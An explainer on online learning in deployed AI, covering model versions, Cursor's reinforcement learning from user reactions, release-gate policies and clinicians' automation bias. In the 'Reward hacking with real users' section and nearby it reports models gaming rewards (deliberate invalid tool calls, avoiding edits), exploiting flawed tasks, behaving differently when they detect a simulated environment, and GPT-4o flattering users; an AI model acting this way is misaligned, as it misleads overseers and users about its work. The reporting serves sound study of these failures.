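# Online learning in deployed AI systems from human approvals and overrides, and the problem of attributing decisions to a model version

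## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to keep learning?

Online learning in deployed AI systems means updating a machine-learning model in small steps while people are using it, on data that their use produces. When a programmer accepts or rejects a suggested line of code, a viewer watches a recommended video to the end, or a radiologist overwrites a suggested diagnosis, the act leaves a record on which the developer can train the model further. Most AI systems do not work this way. Their developers train them, release them and some months later release a replacement, and much of what people call "learning" in deployed AI is a series of such replacements. In both cases, people's responses to earlier outputs may influence later versions of the model, which makes it hard to tell whether a given decision reflects the current model, an earlier one or a person.

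### Parameters, training and versions

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A large model has billions of them, and the whole set is written θ. Given an input x, such as a chest scan, the model computes an output f_θ(x), such as the probability of a disease. The form of the function stays the same from day to day, and θ determines the output for any particular scan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines model weights in its glossary of AI terms as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities.

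Training sets the parameters, which start out as random numbers. An algorithm runs the model on an example, compares the output with a target (such as a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy) and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have brought the output closer to the target. After many examples, the model gives useful outputs on inputs it was not trained on. A model version, or checkpoint, is a fixed set of parameters, saved so that engineers can run it again. Strictly speaking, any further training produces a different version, even if the outputs barely change.

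Further training can also do damage, because the same parameters hold everything the model has learned and training on new material can overwrite the old. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), an explainer for lay readers, gives it as one reason to be glad that the leading chatbots' parameters stay frozen after release. Another is that ill-intentioned users could soon make a chatbot racist if it updated on every reaction. Because the parameters are frozen, telling a chatbot that it did well changes none of them, and a chatbot that seems to remember its user is retrieving notes from a separate database.

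In the experiments of *Learning on the Job* (2026), language models carry out tasks with software tools and receive feedback after each task. Their weights never change, and they learn only through a memory system. An AI system that learns this way can behave differently from one week to the next while the model version stays the same.

### From locked systems to online learning

Some deployed systems are locked, meaning their parameters stay fixed after release. Zagoudis (2019), in a trade-press article, gives two early medical examples: IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease, and Viz.AI Contact, which looks for signs of stroke in CT scans. Only the manufacturer could modify either algorithm, and it had to verify and validate any change by hand. The model's surroundings still change, including the patients, the scanners and the habits of the staff. According to the FDA glossary, a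 locked model also gives the same output each time for the same input. That is true of a typical image classifier but not of most chatbots, which pick their words partly at random, so fixed parameters are the safer test of whether a system is locked.

Under periodic retraining, the model's parameters stay fixed between releases while data accumulate, and the developer then trains a new version to replace the old one. The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper, separates learning from updating. An algorithm learns when new cases change how it will behave. The update happens later, when the new version goes into use, and the same scan can then get a different answer than it did before.

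*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) worked through such a cycle with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, the software added a batch of patients, retrained the model on all the data collected so far and tested this candidate on a fixed set of 4,067 patients. Over the first five rounds, the training set doubled from 8,134 samples to 16,268, and every candidate passed. Before the seventh round, the researchers contaminated the training data with records from another hospital. The resulting candidate detected 70.2% of true sepsis cases, compared with 72.3% for the original model, and the software sent it to clinical review instead of approving it. A release gate is a set of tests like these that an updated version must pass before it goes into use.

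In medicine, "learning" nearly always means this staged procedure, rather than a model adjusting itself at the bedside after each click. By June 2026 the FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning. Afdideh and colleagues describe marketed devices as generally locked after authorisation, although the FDA discussion paper described technologies that could optimise a device's performance in real time. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI*, use "learning" for planned updates, recalibration and drift, and write that they neither assume nor advocate autonomous real-time learning at the bedside. One obstacle to real-time learning is that in many branches of medicine the definitive outcome arrives long after the prediction, and until then there is little to learn from. Another is regulation, and Chinese regulators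 do not allow a device to adapt while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026). Even *Cardiovascular Sciences Research Consortium Think Tank* (2025), which favours letting devices learn from human feedback in low-risk settings, would have developers freeze the model afterwards until the next planned iteration.

Outside medicine, the interval between versions can be much shorter. With frequent automatic release, each version stays fixed while it serves users but is soon replaced. The code-completion tool Cursor Tab, for example, runs on a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours, as Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) report in *Position*. Each suggestion still comes from one checkpoint, but two colleagues using the tool on the same day may receive suggestions from different ones.

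Online learning in the strict sense means training on data as they arrive, without first pausing to collect them. The clearest example is Monolith, a recommendation system from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, a 2022 Interconnects essay by the researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the engineers' description. After release, one copy of the model keeps training on new user actions, and the system periodically copies that model's parameters to the serving model, which answers users. Only the parameters change, not the architecture or the learning procedure. Users therefore still see a series of snapshots, each slightly behind the copy in training. This differs from frequent release only in degree, and for later inquiries, whether anyone saved the snapshots matters more than how quickly the model was updated.

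### Explicit and implicit feedback

Feedback is explicit when a person deliberately judges an output, by approving it, overwriting it or pressing a thumbs-up button. Implicit feedback is a by-product of use, such as clicks, watch time or an edit that a programmer leaves in place. Lambert, in the Interconnects essay, ranks comments from paid reviewers above ordinary use for quality, but observes that ordinary use produces more feedback. A company can pay a few hundred people to criticise its model carefully, while it gets clicks from millions of users for free.

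Explicit signals also vary in value. In *Learning on the Job*, agents receive one of two kinds of feedback after a task. The first is a bare confirmation, like a customer reporting that the issue is resolved or a reviewer signing off, which the paper calls the weakest feedback a deployment produces. The second is a correction, which follows a failed task and contains the full verified sequence of actions that would have succeeded. In clinical settings, approvals correspond to confirmations and overrides to corrections. An override that replaces one diagnosis with another provides a new training target, while an approval only confirms the answer the model already gave.

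Implicit feedback is hard to interpret, often because users do nothing. Lambert mentions that ByteDance's engineers had to handle the delay between users seeing an item and acting on it, and the fact that far more items go without a purchase or a like than receive one. A developer has to choose how long to wait before treating inaction as a rejection. Inaction can also be mistaken for approval, since the programmer who left a line of code untouched may have liked it or may never have read it.

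### Why developers want models to go on learning

Deployed models usually need to keep learning because the conditions they are used in come to differ from their training data. The FDA glossary calls this data drift and lists its medical causes: practices that differ from those where the developers gathered their data, and changes over time in patients' demographics, disease trends and methods of data collection. A model can therefore become less accurate even if no one changes it. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk of a condition, about 20 in every 100 of them should develop it. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, point to models of acute kidney injury whose predictions stopped matching actual rates, and which may need periodic recalibration for that reason. Outside medicine, people's tastes, code libraries and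 the places where people want a taxi also change.

Deployment also yields information that no test set contains. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that only deployment reveals what organisations use a model for and which mistakes it tends to make there, and that laboratories throw this information away. By Patel's figures, 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing goes to answering users and does nothing to improve the model. Patel also raises the best objection, which is that a model able to keep six months of work in its context window (the text it can take into account at once) may learn a job without any change to its weights. Patel replies that a store of raw experience cannot keep growing with every new user, and that compressing experience into weights helps a learner generalise.

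Behdin and colleagues make the strongest case for learning after release in a position paper on reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and shifts towards actions that score higher. They call the usual practice "train-then-fix". Developers train the model, freeze it at release, and retrain it once its performance falls below a threshold set by human experts. Plotted over time, performance looks like the teeth of a saw. Behdin and colleagues argue that freezing is a mistake when both the environment is too complex for the model to master with its available capacity and computing, and a reward signal keeps arriving after release. They call this combination "measurable deployment".

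The paper's argument starts from an earlier definition, under which a problem calls for continual learning if the best learners never stop. Suppose a neural network has 64 parameters, θ, and a procedure adjusts them slightly after each observation. If the adjustments eventually shrink to zero, θ settles at a final value and the learner has stopped. Otherwise, it keeps searching. Stopping is harmless when the learner can reach the best possible θ, and the paper grants that a checkers program that has provably solved the game gains nothing from further play. It argues that most deployments are different because the best θ keeps changing. The system's own actions change its surroundings, as when repeated recommendations alter what a viewer likes, and so do seasons, markets and ageing hardware. The people in charge also revise their goals, and situations arise that no finite training run included.

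They cite a simulation in which a pendulum's joint slowly rusts, and the controller that keeps learning copes while the frozen one fails. They also cite some commercial cases. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft began using online reinforcement learning to match drivers with riders. Every match moves a driver across the city, which changes the matches that are possible next. Before releasing the system everywhere, Lyft's engineers tested it by switching back and forth between policies in live operation. They credited it with millions of extra rides a year and over $30 million in extra annual revenue. The gain is real, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of learning continuously, because a model retrained every night on the same rides might have captured much of it.

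Behdin and colleagues anticipate this objection and partly concede it, since periodic retraining is also a way of learning continually. They dislike that people decide when and how to retrain, because the system could discover a better time and direction for itself. They also respond to the worry that a frozen model is safer because engineers can test it exhaustively. Frozen models decay, they argue, and that decay is unsafe too. This shows that somebody must watch a frozen model and replace it in time, but not that the model should replace itself. Where a bad update can injure a patient, the human decision looks like a safeguard worth the loss in performance.

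A more important premise is that the reward signal "exists and can be trusted". The paper limits its claim to deployments where this holds, and it counts click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates among reliable signals. This is reasonable for Lyft, since a ride either took place or did not. An acceptance is weaker evidence because the person who accepts has already seen the model's proposal. The paper also advises engineers to treat checkpoints as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts", which suits fast learning but is awkward for anyone who must later explain a decision.

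### Three questions about one scan

Suppose a hospital uses an imaging tool to look for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The tool flags a patient's CT scan, a radiologist clicks "approve", and a year later the patient asks where the diagnosis came from. To answer, the hospital needs to know which version of the model produced the output, which past feedback shaped that version, and whether that feedback reflected the radiologists' own judgement or an earlier version's suggestions that they had approved with little scrutiny.

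Even identifying which version of a tool produced an output can be hard. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Fibresolve, which moved from version 1 to version 2 in a single staged update. Version 2 needs the patient's age, sex and a measure of lung capacity as well as the scan; where these are missing, the tool uses version 1. In a test on 300 patients, 29 lacked the lung measurement and were assessed with version 1, so the date of a scan would not show which version had processed it. The output would seldom show this either, because the two versions agreed on 96.7% of cases.

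The other two questions have short answers for Fibresolve because its developers trained version 2 on the same patient collection as version 1, not on users' reactions. If they trained a version 3 on a year of radiologists' approvals and overrides, a log entry could still identify which version analyzed a scan. Finding the feedback behind that version would also require the training records, and even a complete list of approvals would not show which radiologists had formed a view of the scan before they saw the system's suggestion.

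## How does an approval or a rejection change the model?

Pressing "approve" changes a model only indirectly. Software records the click and turns it into a label or a score. A training program uses many of these to calculate a small change to the model's parameters, and engineers test the changed model before copying it to the machines that answer users. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published unusually detailed accounts of this process for two of its models. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit as they type, and Composer is an agent that changes files and runs commands on request.

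### From a keystroke to a training label

An acceptance is easy to record, but software often has to infer a rejection from the user's inaction. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's system in which the editor reports an acceptance when the user presses the Tab key, and a rejection when the user makes some other edit or ten seconds pass. The system therefore records a rejection even if the programmer is still reading a long suggestion after ten seconds. RLinf had too few real users to test this rule, so an AI judge scored the completions instead. The small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, which suggests that the training loop works but not that the rule captures what people think.

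With a chat-based assistant, the user's next message is the evidence of approval or rejection. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, used a language model to label senior engineers' replies to a coding assistant as positive, neutral or negative ("No, revert it", for example, is negative). Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive, since engineers rarely praise an assistant for doing its job. The team had also told the labelling model to choose "neutral" when in doubt, which accounts for some of the imbalance. The model separately recorded whether each criticism was fair, because an engineer may reject work that followed the instructions exactly.

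A correction shows what the user wanted instead. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Tencent collects corrections to code suggestions. When a programmer's editor requests a suggestion, the software records the text just before and after the cursor. It waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, then treats whatever is now between the two recorded passages as the right answer. A language model trims this to the length of a single suggestion, and further checks remove faulty code and stray passwords.

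### The update rule

Whatever form the label takes, the change to the parameters usually follows some version of one rule:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ_old and θ_new are the parameters before and after the update. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model does worse on the training examples. Its gradient, ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter were increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient therefore moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The step size, η, determines how far they move and is usually tiny. RLinf used 0.000002, because a larger step might have erased what the model had already learned.

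For a correction, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the user's version. The loss is 2.3 if that probability was 10%, and 0.69 if it was 50%. Each update makes the user's version slightly more probable when similar code comes up again. Dong and colleagues trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters in this way on 50,000 corrections. Over five months, as they refined the method, the share of suggestions that programmers at Tencent Cloud accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Outside customers accepted 37.6% of suggestions, compared with 25.0% from a model trained without the corrections, so the model had probably learned more than one company's house style.

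The method depends on users' final code being good. A programmer in a hurry may settle for a quick hack, which training then treats as the right answer. Sometimes the right completion is empty, but Dong and colleagues had to limit such examples because a model trained on too many became less likely to suggest anything. With 50,000 samples, one empty example for every ten others worked best.

### When Tab should stay silent

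An approval or rejection alone doesn't show the model a better answer, so the developer has to assign a number to how good or bad the outcome was. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor did this for Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Tab runs every time the user types a character or moves the cursor, and often nobody could know what the programmer will do next. GitHub Copilot once used a small separate model to score each suggestion and hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor instead wanted Tab itself to stop producing suggestions that users would reject.

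In a simplified version of Cursor's scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does better to show nothing. Cursor's engineers, rather than its users, chose this threshold, judging that one useful suggestion makes up for three useless interruptions. Rewards of 0.9 and −0.1 would have put the threshold at 10%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

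### The policy gradient

The update rule still needs a gradient, and no formula links Tab's parameters to a programmer's decision to press a key. The policy gradient theorem gets round this difficulty. A policy, written π(a|s,θ), is the probability that a model with parameters θ takes action a in situation s. For Tab, s is the state of the code and a is a particular suggestion, or none. The reward is R(s,a). In any one situation, the average reward is the sum of π(a|s,θ)R(s,a) over all the possible actions. The parameters affect only π in this sum, and the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of the average reward, J, is therefore

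∇J(θ) = E[R(s,a) ∇log π(a|s,θ)]

where E stands for the average over the situations that come up and the actions that the model takes in them. The engineers can estimate all of this from their logs, because the model supplies the probabilities and the users supply the rewards. A high reward is good and a high loss is bad, so the loss is −J and the update rule moves the parameters towards higher reward. The formula treats the situations as given, although an accepted suggestion becomes part of the code that Tab sees next.

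Suppose that Tab had only one parameter, θ, and that its chance of showing a suggestion in a given situation was 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, the chance is 50% and the gradient of its logarithm is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, an accepted suggestion raises θ by 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.0375, which raises the chance to 50.9%. A rejected suggestion lowers θ by 0.0125, which reduces the chance to 49.7%. When Tab shows no suggestion, the reward is zero and θ stays the same. About three rejections cancel one acceptance, which matches the 25% threshold. In the real model, the same parameters serve everyone, so one programmer's rejection can slightly change the suggestions other programmers see.

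A rejection is more useful when it pushes the model away from the rejected work than when it only makes the model imitate that work less, as the Qwen Team found when it compared ways of using criticism. Ordinary fine-tuning, which imitates all of the assistant's past work, scored an average of 41.8% on three tests of software repair. Dropping the criticised passages lowered the average to 37.2%, because even bad work contains a lot of ordinary, useful code. Keeping them at 80% of their normal weight gave 44.4%. Pushing the model away from the criticised passages did better still, and on one of the three tests it scored 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

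### Why the data must be fresh

The policy gradient formula averages over the actions of the model being trained. Engineers call data from that version on-policy. Suppose that Tab used to show a certain kind of suggestion 80% of the time, and an update cuts this to 20%. A log from before the update then contains four times as many examples of it as the new model would produce, so a gradient calculated from that log is the gradient for the old model. Statistical corrections exist, but they add noise to an already noisy signal.

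Cursor therefore releases each new checkpoint to users and collects their reactions before it takes the next training step, so the feedback that produces a version is always about its predecessor's suggestions. At the rate Jain reports, Tab handles about 25 to 33 million requests in each round of 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers used to accept 25 suggestions in every 100, they would now accept about 25 in every 79. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer interruptions. Cursor designed the reward to achieve this, but someone who saw only the higher acceptance rate might think Tab had become much better at predicting code.

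### Composer and the five-hour cycle

Composer's work is harder to score than Tab's. Composer may edit several files in response to one request, and the user may reject its work by sending an irritated message or undoing a change. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer. The company collects billions of tokens (words and fragments of words) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint and converts the users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights and runs the new version through tests that include its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor deploys the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, which is short enough to keep the data on-policy (generated by the version being trained) or nearly so.

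Models like Composer learn mainly in simulated coding environments. Cursor added live feedback because users are much harder to simulate than computers. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview hosted by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says that a model can also sometimes detect that its environment is fake and then try tricks that it does not use in production.

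Cursor checked the results with an A/B test, in which different users get different versions at the same time. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3%. The first two gains are small and are on measures close to the reward. Cursor did not publish the starting rates or the margins of error.

Live feedback still seems to be a supplement to other training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining to expand the model's general knowledge of code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. When Cursor introduced Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it credited the improvement to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that the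 new model trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, and that Cursor found it exploiting flaws in them.

### Reward hacking with real users

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the developers wanted. Jackson and colleagues report two cases from Composer's live training. Composer calls tools, for instance to read a file or run a command, and some of its calls are invalid. In one case, Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid call, and Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

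Jackson and colleagues describe the model's broken tool calls as deliberate, but the update rule could have produced them without any planning by the model. On a hard task, most honest attempts fail, and each failure makes that kind of attempt less probable. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 100%, so actions that training never penalises become more probable. Broken tool calls were among these actions until Cursor fixed the fault by counting them as negative examples.

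In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made. Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which contain no edits. Cursor wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but nothing in the reward counteracted the shift away from editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function. Cursor had deliberately given Tab a similar incentive, to stay silent when it expects a suggestion to fail.

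Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every stage from data collection to the reward formula may contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object, so each attempt amounts to a bug report. This is a fair point about failures that users notice, as long as their objections reach someone, but with the broken tool calls, Cursor's own software was discarding the evidence. The argument also depends, as Jackson and colleagues say, on the reward capturing what users really want.

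Users may also reward behaviour that is bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was an ordinary release rather than online learning, but it used the same kind of signal. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together. It also admitted that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal (Willison, 2025). In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

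Before OpenAI launched the update, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but good results from A/B tests persuaded the company to go ahead, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The A/B measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Since these ratings had also been part of the reward, a model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups by flattery would do well on the tests too.

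The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model becomes more capable, and that developers must keep rebuilding their checks. This is a particular problem for reward models, which are trained separately to predict what users would prefer. Augment Code's *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (2024) describes an early example for code completion, trained on data from the firm's staff and volunteers. A reward model can score any number of outputs with little computation, but it is a fixed approximation of what people want, and further training tends to push the main model toward outputs where that approximation is wrong. The Qwen Team therefore trained its assistant directly on the labelled replies. This kept the training closer to real opinions, though a language model still had to interpret them.

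### What a release gate can miss

Even when a release gate measures the right things, a model can pass it repeatedly while getting steadily worse. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) calls this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. Some trials aim to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug only has to come close to the latest one, small losses can add up over a long series of drugs.

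Consider a diagnostic model judged by its sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. The gate accepts an update if neither measure falls by more than 5 percentage points and at least one improves. Some tolerance is reasonable, because a maker may want to trade a little of one for more of the other. But suppose each update lowers one measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the measure that falls alternates from one update to the next.

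| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Result against the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.00% | 80.00% | – |
| Update 1 | 77.50% | 81.25% | Pass |
| Update 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% | Pass |
| Update 3 | 76.25% | 80.00% | Pass |
| Update 4 | 77.50% | 77.50% | Pass |
| Update 10 | 73.75% | 73.75% | Pass |

After ten updates the model is more than 6 points worse on both measures, although no single update has failed. Feng and colleagues simulated this pattern with statistical tests on fresh data. Their Reset policy compares each update with the last approved version. Under this policy, the model's sensitivity ended at 71.5%, compared with 78.8% for the original.

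The paper compares Reset with several alternatives, including Fixed, which allows no updates, and Baseline, which compares every update with the original model. BAC, short for "bad approval count", requires an update to be acceptable when compared with every version approved so far. In the table above, BAC would stop update 2, which is worse than the original on both measures.

BAC also limits how many bad updates pass by chance. If a test wrongly passes a bad update 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 bad updates will get through. BAC therefore sets an allowance for the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, which in the simulations was 0.2 over 15 rounds. Each test uses up part of the allowance, and that part becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. A variant called BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios") gives the maker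 a larger allowance after a new version proves clearly better than an earlier benchmark.

| Policy | Sensitivity at the end, when updates slowly get worse | Sensitivity at the end, when updates improve and then fluctuate | Average sensitivity, when updates improve quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
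| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

No policy was best in all three simulations. Baseline stops the slow decline, but it allows a model that has improved a lot to lose much of that gain, because a mediocre version still beats the original. BAC and BABR avoided both problems, but they lost some performance when the updates were good, because proving that an update is safe takes time.

When a developer releases updates often, even tiny losses can add up. A five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 releases a year. A loss of 0.01 percentage points per release is far too small for a test suite to detect, but it would come to about 17 points over a year if every loss went the same way. Qualities in the reward are unlikely to decline like this because training pushes them up, but qualities in neither the reward nor the tests lack that protection. A developer can guard against slow decline by also comparing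 each candidate with a version saved months earlier, or by requiring improvement instead of tolerating small losses. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company follows the second rule for Copilot's completions and ships a new model only when statistically significant improvements hold up in developers' real work.

Feng and colleagues designed their policies for a stable patient population. In a simulation where the better model later became the worse one, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% when the original model was left unchanged. Even with a stable population, neither BAC nor BABR can control errors indefinitely without losing much of the benefit of updating. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

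*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a policy for approving model updates when the population changes. The policy learns from monitoring data how readily to approve updates, and it lets the deployed model abstain from a prediction for a fixed penalty. If the population changes only gradually, the average loss per patient stays below the abstention penalty plus a small margin. This guarantee also requires a correct diagnosis for every monitored patient, which a hospital does not have if its only record is a clinician's click on the model's suggestion.

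## What does a clinician's approval or override tell the system?

A clinician's approval or override records what the clinician did with the model's suggestion, but training treats it as the correct answer. A label is independent if the person or test that produced it would have given the same answer whatever the model suggested. Most approvals are not independent in this sense, and many overrides have little to do with whether the suggestion was right.

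### What may lie behind a click

Suppose a model labels a chest X-ray as pneumonia and the doctor approves. If the doctor wrote down "pneumonia" before opening the model's output, the approval is good evidence because two separate readings of the image agree. If the doctor saw the output first, the agreement is weaker evidence, because the suggestion may have changed what the doctor noticed. If the doctor approved without looking at the image, the label only repeats the model's output, yet all three approvals can look identical in the record.

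Overrides are ambiguous too. The doctor may think the suggestion is wrong, or may agree with it but do something else because the patient refuses the drug, the clinic is running an hour late or the hospital has no free bed. A training program that receives only the click will count every override as a model error.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta et al., 2026) describes three hypothetical clinicians who receive the same sound advice to start a heart-failure patient on an SGLT2 inhibitor. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training believes the advice but has never started anyone on the drug, so he overrides it and refers the patient to a cardiologist. Another early-career clinician accepts, as she does with 95% of recommendations. A simple training algorithm would treat the two acceptances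 as evidence for the drug and the override as evidence against it, although only the experienced doctor really assessed the advice.

### An invented example

Take 1,000 scans on which a model is wrong 100 times. Clinicians override 60 of the wrong answers and nothing else. (The numbers are invented, and they flatter the clinicians, who in practice also reject some right answers.)

| | Approved | Overridden | Total |
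|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Model wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

Recorded agreement is 94%, but the model's accuracy is 90%. Clinicians overrode 60 of its 100 wrong answers, and those overrides improve the training data. The other 40 enter the data as approved, with nothing to distinguish them from the 900 right answers, and retraining on them can teach the model to repeat its mistakes.

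An approval is still worth something here. Its value depends on how much more often clinicians approve right answers than wrong ones:

P(approve | right) / P(approve | wrong) = 1.0 / 0.4 = 2.5

Before anyone reviews a scan, the odds that the model is right are 9 to 1. An approval multiplies those odds by 2.5, raising them to 22.5 to 1, a probability of about 96%. If clinicians approved everything, an approval would leave the odds unchanged.

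Agreement also rises when clinicians check less. If busy clinicians catch only 20 of the 100 errors, agreement rises to 98% while the number of wrong labels doubles to 80. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, advise hospitals to monitor override patterns after launching a tool. That is sensible, but a falling override rate may mean either that the model has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking it.

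### How readily clinicians accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers usually measure it by planting errors in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output critically, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered suggestions. The other half could consult suggestions that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians who did not know the group assignments marked the diagnostic reasoning, and the average score was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases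 in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Using the suggestions was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

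| Readers | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience sometimes protects clinicians from following misleading AI advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents worked through 15 synthetic breast-imaging cases. They recommended the right management 84.0% of the time when the AI's risk estimate fitted the case and 67.3% when it did not. Advanced residents scored 90.7% and 89.3%, so nearly all of the fall came from the beginners. The residents also had much less confidence in the misleading estimates, which suggests these were fairly easy to spot.

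All three experiments used planted errors and put no patient at risk, so a hospital can't use them to estimate how many mistakes its own staff let through. Evidence from routine work is harder to interpret. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary et al., 2026) compared a period when radiologists at one hospital had no AI with a later period when they could choose to view a fracture detector's output. Disagreement between the radiologists and the software fell from 15.6% to 12.6%, while the share of fractures that the radiologists found barely changed. The drop in disagreement might be automation bias, but the software was also more accurate on the second group of patients, so easier cases may explain it.

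### When the clinician is right

Clinicians are often right to follow the AI. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, compared readers' answers before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 (9.6 among students). In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists reading brain MRI findings changed 128 of 500 diagnoses after consulting a language model, improving 104 and worsening 24. Changes like these make the labels more accurate but less independent of the AI.

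Overrides can be very good evidence that a system made a mistake. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,409 head CT scans from Moscow. The radiologists could see the output of commercial software that looks for bleeding inside the skull. They disagreed with the software on 354 scans, and experts sided with the radiologists on 338 of them (95%). In 293 of those 338 cases, the radiologist had dismissed a false alarm. But the radiologists left out 12 real bleeds that the software had flagged. The experts found no bleed that both had missed, perhaps partly because they had access to both readings.

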